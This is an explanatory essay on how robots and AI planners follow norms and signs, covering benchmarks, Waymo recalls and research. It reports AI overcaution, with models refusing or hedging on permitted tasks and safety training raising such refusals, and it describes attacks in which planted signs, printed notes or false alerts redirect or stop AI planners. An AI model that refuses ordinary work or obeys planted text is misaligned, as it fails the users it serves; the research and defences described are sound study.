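If three of five people say that the robot is avoiding someone, a model that gives the same answer scores 0.6, the highest possible score for that question.

The best model, o4-mini, scored 0.62. The average person scored 0.60, so the model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. The highest possible score was 0.74, which required giving people's most common answer to each question. A program that applied handwritten rules to the pedestrians' estimated positions scored 0.64, so a robot may not need a vision-language model to answer such questions.

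These averages can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. In a crowd, most pedestrians probably don't affect the robot's path, and 84 percent of the time o4-mini answered that the robot wasn't considering the pedestrian. It rarely answered that the robot was yielding to someone, and in more than half of those cases no human respondent had given that answer.

Munje and colleagues also asked models to choose the robot's next position from several marked points. o4-mini chose the same point as the human operator 36 percent of the time. This rose to 39 percent when the prompt included the model's own answers about the pedestrians, and to 46 percent when it included people's answers. So a better understanding of the scene seems to lead to better choices, although the operator's route was probably not the only considerate one.

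### Rules that models know and still break

*NormAct*'s planners broke the norm in 36.2 percent of trials even after reading the rule, so a failure to infer the norm can't explain those violations. The researchers had another model label each failure by cause. As the guidance became more explicit, failures to recognize the norm fell from 47.3 to 32.8 and then 12.5 percent of all trials. Failures in which the planner sacrificed the norm to the goal, or the reverse, rose from 6.8 to 18.0 and then 21.9 percent. A person who checked 120 of the labels agreed with 97, so the broad trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

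In one errand, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions. Some of the people nearby are talking to each other, and someone else is free to talk. Replacing the general reminder with the rule against interrupting raised compliance from 74.0 to 92.7 percent, but the share of trials in which the planner both followed the rule and completed the errand fell from 54.0 to 42.7 percent. With the specific rule, the planner therefore complied but failed the errand in half of the trials. Under the scoring rules, this means that it asked nobody, although it could have asked the person who was free.

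In the formula for the broom in the doorway, stating a rule therefore seems to raise φ, the weight a planner gives to other people's wishes, as well as ℓ, its belief about what those wishes are. This would help explain why planners that ignored the unstated norm sometimes gave up the errand when somebody mentioned it.

A model that is given a rule must still recognize what the rule applies to. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave models a robot's physical limit, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, they broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases.

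The pictures are part of ASIMOV-2.0, a set of safety tests that also draws on hospital injury reports. In written scenes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3 percent of the time on average. All the models did worse on video, with a gap of 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for GPT-5. A model may correctly identify the risk of a fall when told that an old man is on a wobbly chair, yet miss it on video, where it has to recognize the chair, the man and the wobble. Training can help models obey stated limits. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on only 200 examples of listing every object and checking each against the limit, and it then broke fewer limits than any of the major models.

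Designers might also try to write down enough general rules in advance. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the first version of ASIMOV. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether an action, such as leaving a freshly mopped school hallway without putting up warning signs, was undesirable in a given situation.

With no written rules, the model agreed with people 83.6 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 87.7 percent with a "constitution" of 128 rules that ran to almost 300,000 characters, and to 88.8 percent with a two-line constitution based on the idea of a good person. With a constitution, the model also had to answer a different question, whether the action violated the rules, so the rules may not account for the whole gain.

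The long constitution had a clear advantage only when the researchers told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad. Agreement was then 80.9 percent with the long constitution and 61.3 percent with the two lines. Detailed rules seem most useful as a safeguard against a model's bad judgment, but applying them also takes good judgment. In a live demonstration, the model objected to someone cutting a banana, because it had a rule about fragile items.

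### Learning a rule that exists in only one place

Most of the norms in these tests are familiar, and models could have learned them from text. A robot that starts work in a care home also has to learn local norms, such as when someone may change the television channel. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn norms they can't have known in advance. It used 50 invented, arbitrary norms in simple grid worlds laid out as cafés, shops and other public places. For example, some norms close off an area, some require people to line up in a zigzag, and some reserve seats for people with a certain shirt color.

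The model controls a newcomer who has errands to do among five to nine simulated residents. At each step the newcomer's reward is

R = R_task − λ · ω

where R_task rewards progress on the errand, ω is 1 if the step broke the hidden norm and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but a red X then marks the offender for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the researchers fix the model's belief about the norm and test it on new errands, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm.

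| | Errand completed with no violations, same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm stated | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The human figure covers 25 of the norms and uses the best performance on each, so a typical person would score lower. Stating the norm more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than obeying it. When told the rule, the planners in *NormAct* reached the goal and complied only half of the time, perhaps because there are many more ways to go wrong in a kitchen than on a grid with five possible moves. The two strongest models did almost as well in new layouts, so they had mostly learned how to behave and not just which squares to avoid.

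The models learned mainly from their own penalties, less from seeing others penalized, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred that nobody was allowed to come within six squares of a member of another group. It saw residents do so 173 times without a penalty, but revised the inference only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

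A robot that learns this way has to break a rule before it can follow it. This may be tolerable for a seating custom but not for a police line, and at a fire exit the first mistake could kill people. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others. Its success rate rose from zero to 13.7 percent at best, but it got no better at learning from watching others. For now, an operator who knows the local norms would do better to state them, or perhaps post them on a sign that robots can read.

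### Too much caution

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on the related problem of hazards that a robot meets during a task. Each of the 1,632 tasks comes with a single picture or a short sequence of pictures. The model must identify any risk, choose a type of response, such as going ahead, taking precautions, asking a question or refusing, and propose a workable next step.

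Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response, identified the risk correctly and proposed an adequate next step in 56.1 percent of single-picture tasks and 61.5 percent of sequence tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so in 55.8 and 57.2 percent. In the single-picture tasks, Opus 5.5 chose the wrong type of response 27.4 percent of the time. It chose the right type but misidentified the risk in 3.0 percent of tasks, and it got both right but proposed an inadequate next step in 13.5 percent.

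Unlike the planners in *NormAct*, these models were more often too cautious than not cautious enough. In the single pictures, Opus 5.5 went straight ahead in only 4.6 percent of the tasks that called for a precaution, a question or a refusal. But it held back or added conditions in 49.2 percent of the tasks that it should simply have carried out, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.7 percent. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because this one covers hazards rather than norms and used newer models. But the prompts probably account for some of the difference, because they listed precautions and refusal among the possible responses. Like *NormAct*'s general reminder, such a list hints that there may be something to find, and an ordinary request to a robot doesn't.

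Safety training can make models even more overcautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples. Afterward, it agreed to none of the harmful tasks in the sequences, down from 13.9 percent, but it also held back on 71.9 percent of the tasks that it should simply have carried out, up from 47.4 percent.

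## Signs and markings that are missing, outdated or misread

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On May 18, seven of the company's driverless taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed freeway lane and into active roadworks. In June, Waymo recalled the 3,871 vehicles that could use freeways without a driver.

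The third premise of the argument for relying on places is that the information they provide is current and correct. Worn paint, a traffic light without power or a map made before the roadworks can make this premise false even if nobody means to mislead. In other failures, including several of Waymo's, the sign was accurate but the machine either didn't recognize it or gave it too little weight.

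### Closed freeway lanes

Companies must report safety defects they find in their vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the freeway entries may have happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone, because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognize the signs. For the Bay Area entries, Waymo did not rule out either cause.

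An invented example shows how either cause could send a car into the roadworks. Suppose a truck brakes hard in front of a car, and the only way around it is through a gap in some cones. Let p be the probability, according to the software, that the gap leads into a construction zone. C is the penalty for entering one and H the penalty for staying behind the truck. The car goes through the gap when

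p · C < H

With C = 100 and H = 20, the car should go through only if p is below 0.2. Software that fails to recognize the cones might put p at 0.05, and the car goes through. Software that recognizes them almost perfectly (p = 0.95) but sets C at only 20 also sends the car through, because 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is less than H.

A competent driver who saw a ramp-closure sign would continue to the next ramp. Drivers who realized too late that they had entered roadworks would slow down and look for a way out, whereas Waymo's report describes cars driving through "at speed".

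Waymo's remedy, detailed to NHTSA on July 2, addressed both causes. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and let remote staff help more. Freeway rides began to resume on June 25, and every affected vehicle had the new software by June 29.

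The problem came back in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, then recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

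Five of the Phoenix entries happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Cars that run the same software are likely to misread the same cones in the same way. Suppose 200 cars pass a confusing closure each night. If each car independently has a 1 percent chance of entering, two will enter on an average night, and the chance of ten or more is below one in 10,000. If the software instead misreads the layout on one night in 100 and sends all 200 cars in, the average is still two a night. Road workers can watch for one stray car much more easily than for a stream of them. But the fleet's operator can warn every other car after the first mistake, if somebody notices it in time.

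### A roadblock that moves

On November 6, a Waymo came up behind highway patrol cars running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, often because someone is clearing debris or a wreck ahead. The Waymo tried to pass anyway, briefly driving onto the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it.

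In a traffic break, police weave across a freeway with their lights flashing to hold traffic back. No standard sign announces one, and many drivers have never heard of the practice. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by a first traffic break after moving to California, but still slowing down and staying behind the police. A driver can infer that the officers probably want traffic to stay back, because weaving across the lanes would make little sense if they were just trying to get somewhere.

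The Waymo presumably detected the patrol cars, since it was trying to get around them. It may have classified them as slow vehicles, which drivers are normally allowed to overtake. Whether to overtake a patrol car with flashing lights depends on why it is there. A rule never to do so would have prevented the attempt, but it would also leave a robotaxi stuck behind a patrol car parked on a city street with its lights on.

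### Water of unknown depth

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40-mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep, and the car slowed down but still drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

There was no sign to misread. The information that mattered was what Gibson called an affordance, in this case whether the road could support a car. A flooded road can do so only if the water is shallow and slow enough, and its depth usually isn't visible from the surface. A camera may not have been able to establish more than "potentially untraversable", the phrase in Waymo's report. The mistake was to slow down rather than stop and turn around, as a careful driver who couldn't see the bottom would. Slowing down is a good compromise when a car may have entered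 a construction zone, because it gives the car more time to avoid workers and reduces the harm if it hits something, but it doesn't make a car less likely to float in a flood.

### Two rules and a school bus

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a bus with both signals on and its crossing arm extended, which keeps children from walking too close to the front bumper. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* also mentions a letter from the Austin school district listing 19 incidents.

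The cars had detected the signals. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behavior to a conflict between two reasonable rules. One made the car stop for the bus, and the other made it get out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was waiting, its software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so the car drove on. A human driver would be unlikely to make this mistake, because a bus with its stop arm out isn't about to move.

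Both rules had been in the software for some time without causing this behavior. It began after a release on August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then classified the car as being in the way more often, and the behavior appeared because nothing specified which of the two rules took priority. A designer who changes one part of such a system may therefore have to retest how the car responds to signs, even when the change is unrelated to them.

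Waymo's update added an explicit rule that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over moving out of its way. All 3,067 affected cars had the update by November 17, 2025, but according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, Austin school officials counted at least five more cases afterward.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the repair had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without being cited. The later incidents may also have causes other than the conflict that Waymo fixed.

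### A worn line and a crushed barrier

The clearest case of a misleading marking is a crash on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on March 23, 2018. A Tesla Model X was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that its driver was supposed to supervise. An exit ramp branched off to the left, and the pavement between the ramp and the car's lane widened into a wedge that ended at a concrete barrier. The car steered into the wedge as if it were a lane. It lost track of the slower vehicle it had been following, sped up from about 62 to 71 miles per hour and hit the barrier, killing the driver.

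In a 2020 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, attributed the steering to limits in Autopilot's vision software. The line between the car's lane and the wedge was worn, and the system probably followed the clearer line on the wedge's other side. An attentive person would have seen the two lines diverge and the concrete ahead. This driver had told his family that the car tended to steer toward that barrier, but on the day of the crash he was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

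The road also lacked a working collapsible cushion in front of the concrete to absorb the force of a crash. Another car had crushed it eleven days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The board concluded that the driver would probably have survived if the cushion had been intact.

Worn paint is common, so a machine that drives on public roads must be designed to handle it. One safeguard is to check the paint against other evidence. A space between painted lines that keeps getting wider, has no other cars in it and ends in concrete is unlikely to be a lane. The board also repeated an earlier recommendation that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which in effect would require an explicit list of suitable roads.

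Robots that move among pedestrians can misjudge the ground. In July 2017, a Knightscope security robot fell down some steps into a fountain at an office and shopping complex in Washington, D.C. The company said that the robot had skidded on loose bricks. Loose bricks can look as firm as any others, but a person would probably have felt them shift and stepped away from the edge. Keeping the patrol route a few meters from the steps would have been a simple precaution, though it would have left the fountain's edge unpatrolled.

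### Traffic lights without power

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. California law requires drivers to treat a junction whose lights are out as an all-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Some Waymo cars stopped at these junctions and stayed there, blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service.

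Waymo's software already included the rule, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in some cases a car would first send a request to remote staff to confirm what it should do. This is sensible when one light fails, but during the citywide outage many cars sent requests at once, and the responses were slow.

One standard remedy for an unclear scene is for the machine to ask a person for help, but this fails when too many cars ask at once. If 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute. They can easily handle 30 requests a minute, but if 50 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. A fleet operator therefore has to plan for times when every car is unsure for the same reason.

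A dark signal also differs from a worn line because the machine has to detect that something is missing. A junction with no working light looks much like one that never had a light, especially at night, when unlit lamps are hard to see. A map of traffic light locations solves this problem, since a car that expects a light and detects none can infer a power failure. The car's own camera might have failed instead, but if forty cars report dark lights within ten minutes, the cameras are probably working. Waymo's repair similarly gave its cars data about outages, so that they could cross with less hesitation.

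### How long information stays true

The second recall that Waymo filed in November 2026 concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the collision that prompted it happened when a Waymo was following an officer's directions and something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6.

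A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing truck remembers the last signal for a few seconds. But an old signal can also be dangerous, because the officer may have stopped this lane and waved on the cross traffic in the meantime. A simple model assumes that a piece of information is equally likely to become outdated at any moment. The probability that it still holds after a time t is then

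P(still true) = exp(−t / T)

where T is how long such information lasts on average. The lifetimes in the table are rough guesses.

| Information | Average lifetime T | After 3 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 day | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer's hand signal | 40 seconds | 93% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| An overnight lane closure | 8 hours | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| The layout of painted lanes | 5 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

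A machine should rely on its memory of a hand signal for only a few seconds, about as long as a truck takes to pass. It can use a lane map that is a month old, but a list of closures is too old to use after one night. When a map and a sign disagree, the machine should usually trust the newer one. A temporary sign at a freeway ramp is almost certainly newer than the map, so a car should follow the sign unless something suggests that a crew forgot to take it down.

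The Phoenix cars must have been following routes that treated the ramps as open, although the closures had been planned in advance. Because the cars had not recognized the signs, the outdated route was the only information left, so the map did not strictly override a cue. In May 2024, an empty Waymo in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole that stood level with the roadway, with yellow lines on the ground and no curb. Its software had given the pole a low score for the damage a collision would cause, and its map lacked the hard edge of the drivable area. Waymo corrected both the score and the map.

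Gates are hard to represent in a stored map because the same driveway may be open at noon and closed at six. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles after at least 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, though it had already corrected the software by the end of 2024. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year before the recall because some of the objects were plainly visible and a competent driver would have avoided them. A sensor may miss a thin chain but still detect the posts at either end, and people who see two posts beside a driveway look for something between them.

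Outdated maps can also mislead people. In September 2022, a man in Hickory, North Carolina, died after driving at night off a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. According to his family's lawsuit, Google Maps had directed him across it. The barriers that normally closed the road were missing. An updated map or a barrier might have saved him.

### What the repairs added

Most of these repairs gave the machine explicit information that it had failed to get from its surroundings. Waymo stated that a school bus takes priority over keeping out of the way, and construction zones over certain other hazards. It also gave its cars facts that nobody could have observed at the scene, such as the extent of a power failure. After the flood, it used weather limits and map changes to keep the cars away from areas where high-speed roads might be under water.

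Better recognition of cones, by contrast, helps a car learn from the place itself. In principle this is the more valuable repair, because a car that can recognize any construction zone doesn't need a list of them, and a list of planned closures won't include a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago after a crash. It is also harder to verify. Engineers can check fairly directly whether one rule now outranks another, but they can only estimate from many examples whether a car will recognize the next unusual arrangement of cones. The incidents in October and November suggest that the June examples didn't cover enough of these arrangements.

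Restricting where the cars may go works immediately and doesn't require them to understand cones or water. Waymo used it in May, after the flood and again in November. But the restriction has to be much broader than the problem. Waymo's cars had to stop using all freeways, including stretches where nothing had gone wrong, whereas a driver who has trouble with roadworks avoids only the roadworks.

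The timing of the repairs also weakens the conclusion that designers need to state only what the place doesn't supply, because they first have to know what is missing, and here they learned it from failures. Waymo's first known school-bus case occurred on September 22, 2025, and its engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that such events had become more frequent. A list of the bus's signals would not have revealed the problem beforehand, since the car recognized all of them. Simulated tests might have, if somebody had thought to test a long wait behind a bus after the prediction software changed.

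Recall reports are a biased sample, though, because they describe the closures that cars entered and leave out those they avoided. Cars crossed thousands of dark signals in one day, which suggests that the ordinary rule usually worked, even though the news focused on the cars that stalled. The repairs therefore show which kinds of guidance were missing, but not how much of a car's acceptable behavior comes from the road.

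### Human drivers misread roads too

According to company figures that Potter cites, Waymo's cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do over the same distance.

These figures barely reflect the failures on freeways, because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate. The risk falls mainly on road workers, who have removed the road's usual protections on the assumption that drivers will respect the cones. A regulator can therefore accept that the cars are safer on average and still object to this behavior. But a ban would lead some passengers to ride with human drivers instead, and more of them would be hurt if Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways. That advantage may be smaller there, since the overall figures combine freeways with city streets.

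People make nearly all of the same mistakes. For a 2023 survey by American school transportation directors, bus drivers counted illegal passes on a single day, which led to an estimate of more than 40 million in a school year. Federal health officials say that more than half of the people who drown in American floods had driven into the water. About 900 people die each year in American work zone crashes. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on the 2025 recall.

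Many drivers who pass a school bus are looking at a phone or are in a hurry, and most of them could explain the rule if asked. Waymo's cars, however, passed the bus because of how their rules fitted together. A fine may persuade a hurried driver to wait next time, but it can't add a missing priority to software. An engineer can add it for thousands of cars within two weeks, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people.

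Which human drivers serve as the standard also matters. A fleet with a few dozen school-bus violations may look acceptable compared with the average driver, but less so compared with the careful and competent driver described in Britain's draft principles, who almost never passes a stopped school bus. That driver may well be confused by their first traffic break, but will slow down before working out what the police are doing.

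## Signs that a machine should not obey

In November 2026, California kept Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways because they had driven past cones that closed some lanes. Meanwhile, the company's cars in Denver were responding to false closures, set up by a man who used cones to trap them on city streets. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) counts more than 30 incidents. Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) reports that the cars' software treats cones as marking an area it must not enter. The man also throws eggs at the cars, but the district attorney's office saw no crime because there was no damage.

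Written signs pose the same dilemma, because a machine that ignores text will miss "Road closed", but one that obeys all text can be directed by anyone who prints a sign. A misleading sign is text or a symbol, placed by accident or on purpose, that would lead a machine to act wrongly if the machine obeyed it. A camera can rarely establish the third premise, that whoever posted the sign was entitled to do so.

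### Three signs that read "Turn right"

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes three street scenes in which a car comes to a sign reading "Turn right". In one, the sign leads the car around a roadblock. In another, it has nothing to do with the car's trip, like a sign for a parking lot. In the last, someone has put it up to send the car over a cliff. The car should obey only the sign at the roadblock, but a program that uses only the wording can't tell the three apart.

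Chang and colleagues call ignoring a useful sign a fail-closed error and following a misleading one a fail-open error. Both can be dangerous. For example, a car that ignores a sign warning of a roadblock may drive into the roadblock.

The researchers tested seven vision-language models on image editing and on household tasks for a robot arm. In each case, text in the picture called for something other than what the user had asked for. A model counted as following the text if its plan matched the text more closely than it matched the user's instruction. Most of the models could read more than 80 percent of the texts, so failure to read them explains little of the results that follow.

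Chang and colleagues then added two steps before planning. They call the model once to list all the text and symbols in the picture, and again to judge whether these should override the user, based on rules for that kind of setting.

| Model | Helpful text followed | Misleading text followed | Helpful, with added steps | Misleading, with added steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
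| GPT-4o | 65% | 8% | 99% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% | 98% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2% | 1.5% | 90% | 0.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 3% | 91% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 3% | 0% | 38% | 0% |

Without the added steps, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but only because it ignored nearly all text. A test with only misleading signs would have ranked it among the safest models. Similarly, when a filter removed all instructions from the picture, GPT-4o followed neither misleading nor helpful text.

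Both added steps, listing the text and then judging it, were necessary. When Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the text but didn't judge it, it followed misleading text 36 percent of the time, up from 5.5 percent with both steps. When it judged the text without listing it first, it followed almost no helpful text.

These scores appear to come from the study's 250 image-editing cases, in which the helpful texts were copyright notices and requests not to edit the picture. They don't measure how often a robot would follow a safety sign. Chang and colleagues report that models were most vulnerable to misleading text in the robot tasks. Across both kinds of task, the added steps reduced the average rate at which models followed misleading text to about 2.5 percent, and most models followed more than 95 percent of helpful text.

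A few demonstrations are closer to street conditions. A robot arm controlled by GPT-4o packed a toy into a box despite a handwritten warning that the paint was wet, and it refused a legitimate request because of words in a nearby artwork. In edited street photographs, a driving model chose to go ahead at a "Road closed" sign and followed an instruction on a billboard to turn right. With the added steps, the models chose correctly each time, but these are single cases.

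Another limitation is that the planner drops the user's instruction and acts only on the text whenever the judging step classifies the text as helpful. A robot that reads a "Wet paint" note on a table should still make a delivery to the shelf next to it. The scores don't show how current models behave, because developers have since released much stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which *EmbodiSafety* tested.

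### Robots that read correctly and act wrongly

Earlier research mostly tried to make machines misperceive signs. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that image classifiers misclassified them as other signs, and in 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues found that driver-assistance systems could mistake projected images for real objects. Such attacks are harder on the road than in a laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to keep the system from detecting it even once.

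A sign can mislead a machine even when the camera reads it perfectly, so a sharper camera doesn't help and may make the problem worse. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 records of attacks, calls this a problem of "semantic authority", because the machine treats text as a command when it should treat it only as information.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on three simulated systems and a real robotic vehicle. The highest success rates were 95.5 percent for a drone that tracks objects, 81.8 percent for a driving model, 72.8 percent for a drone choosing where to land, and at least 87 percent for the real vehicle. The researchers used a program to search for signs that worked, so these rates reflect what a determined attacker could achieve. Simple signs sometimes failed, for instance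 when the driving model could see pedestrians crossing.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary printed notes, 20 misleading and one harmless, in 5,670 trials. The researchers photographed a real workspace where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, and asked three models for a plan. No robot carried out the plans. The harmless note never changed the outcome.

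For each model, the share of trials in which a note misled it is roughly

P(misled) = P(mentions the note) × P(complies, if it mentions the note)

because the models almost never complied without mentioning the note in their reasoning. The last three columns of the table give the share of trials in which the model was still misled after the researchers added a safeguard.

| | Mentioned note | Complied if mentioned | Misled | Told to ignore text | Second call checks plan | Text masked |
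|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When GPT-4o wasn't misled, it often hadn't mentioned the note. If it attended to every note and its rate of compliance stayed the same, notes would mislead it in about 77 percent of trials instead of 27. More explicit instructions didn't protect the models. When the operator stated the whole sorting rule instead of just a destination, notes misled GPT-4o in 31.8 percent of trials, up from 19.2, and Gemini in 41.2 percent, up from 21.3.

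The task required no reading, so masking all text looks like a perfect remedy here. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the safeguards could impair a robot that has to read shelf labels or medicine packages.

A sign can also mislead a robot about what an object is. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) found that printed labels made a robot in a simulated home pursue the wrong object in 67.8 percent of 59 episodes. The robot stored the wrong identification in its map of the home, so the mistake persisted after the label was out of view, and in some episodes it delivered the wrong object. The researchers chose these 59 episodes from 1,199 because in them they could separate the effect of the labels from the robot's ordinary failures. They had added CLIP, an image-recognition model from 2021 that is known to confuse text with objects, to the robot. The robot's original detector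 doesn't have this weakness, so replacing CLIP could prevent much of the problem. Limiting who can give the robot orders wouldn't prevent it, because the labels didn't contain any orders.

When several robots share a planner, text that one robot reads can affect the others. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, found this in simulated kitchen robots whose observations all went into a single request to a language model. Giving each robot its own request reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The robots received the notices as text rather than as images, so the results probably overestimate how often a real notice would work.

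### False warnings

If a robot stops at every warning, genuine or not, anyone who knows this can stop it at will. This is a problem with the obvious precaution of letting signs make a machine more careful but never less. The Denver cars were being careful in just this way.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, gave false safety alerts to a simulated home robot that listens for spoken ones. Single alerts stopped the robot about 2 to 34 percent of the time on average, depending on the alert, and the rate reached 98.3 percent in the worst case, during a longer conversation. The researchers tried several instructions to make four models more skeptical, but every instruction that reduced false stops also reduced the response to real hazards. Some robots that no longer stopped got stuck acknowledging alerts and still didn't do their work.

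A general instruction to be cautious has the opposite drawback, because it can make a machine more likely to stop for a false warning. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested newer models as office software agents rather than as robots. Each of 51 tasks had an ordinary version and one with a false warning in an untrustworthy document. Gemini 3 Flash completed the ordinary version but not the one with the warning on 9.8 percent of tasks. That share rose to 86.3 percent when the instructions put caution first. It rose from 21.6 to 64.7 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27.5 to 41.2 percent for GPT-5.4. An operator who responds to an accident by telling a whole fleet to be more careful may therefore make the fleet much easier to stop.

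### What gives a sign authority

People rarely verify who posted a sign, but they notice whether it looks official, whether it is in a sensible place and whether it fits the rest of the scene. They also consider what they would lose by obeying a sign that turns out to be false. This last consideration can be put as a formula. Let p be the probability that a sign is genuine, I the loss from ignoring a genuine sign and O the loss from obeying a false one. Obeying is better when

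p > O / (O + I)

Suppose a delivery robot is about to rest a parcel on a bench when it sees a handwritten "Wet paint" note. Ignoring a genuine note would ruin the paint and the parcel, a loss of 50. Obeying a false one would mean finding another spot, a loss of 1. The robot should obey if the chance that the note is genuine is more than about 2 percent. Now suppose a sign tells couriers to take their parcels to a different address. Obeying a false sign might lose a patient's medicine, a loss of 200, while ignoring a genuine one would mean a phone call and some delay, a loss of 5. The robot should then be about 98 percent sure that the sign is genuine before it obeys, and a sheet of paper on a door doesn't justify that much confidence.

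The "Wet paint" note doesn't look official, but painters write such notes by hand, so nobody expects it to. It also needs less authority than an order, because anyone who knows that the paint is wet can usefully say so, whether or not they own the bench. The robot mainly has to consider whether the note is plausible where it is. It is plausible on a shiny bench beside a paint tray, but not on a carpet. A similar check helped Steinberg and Gal's robots, which rarely stopped for false alerts about hazards that a camera could see.

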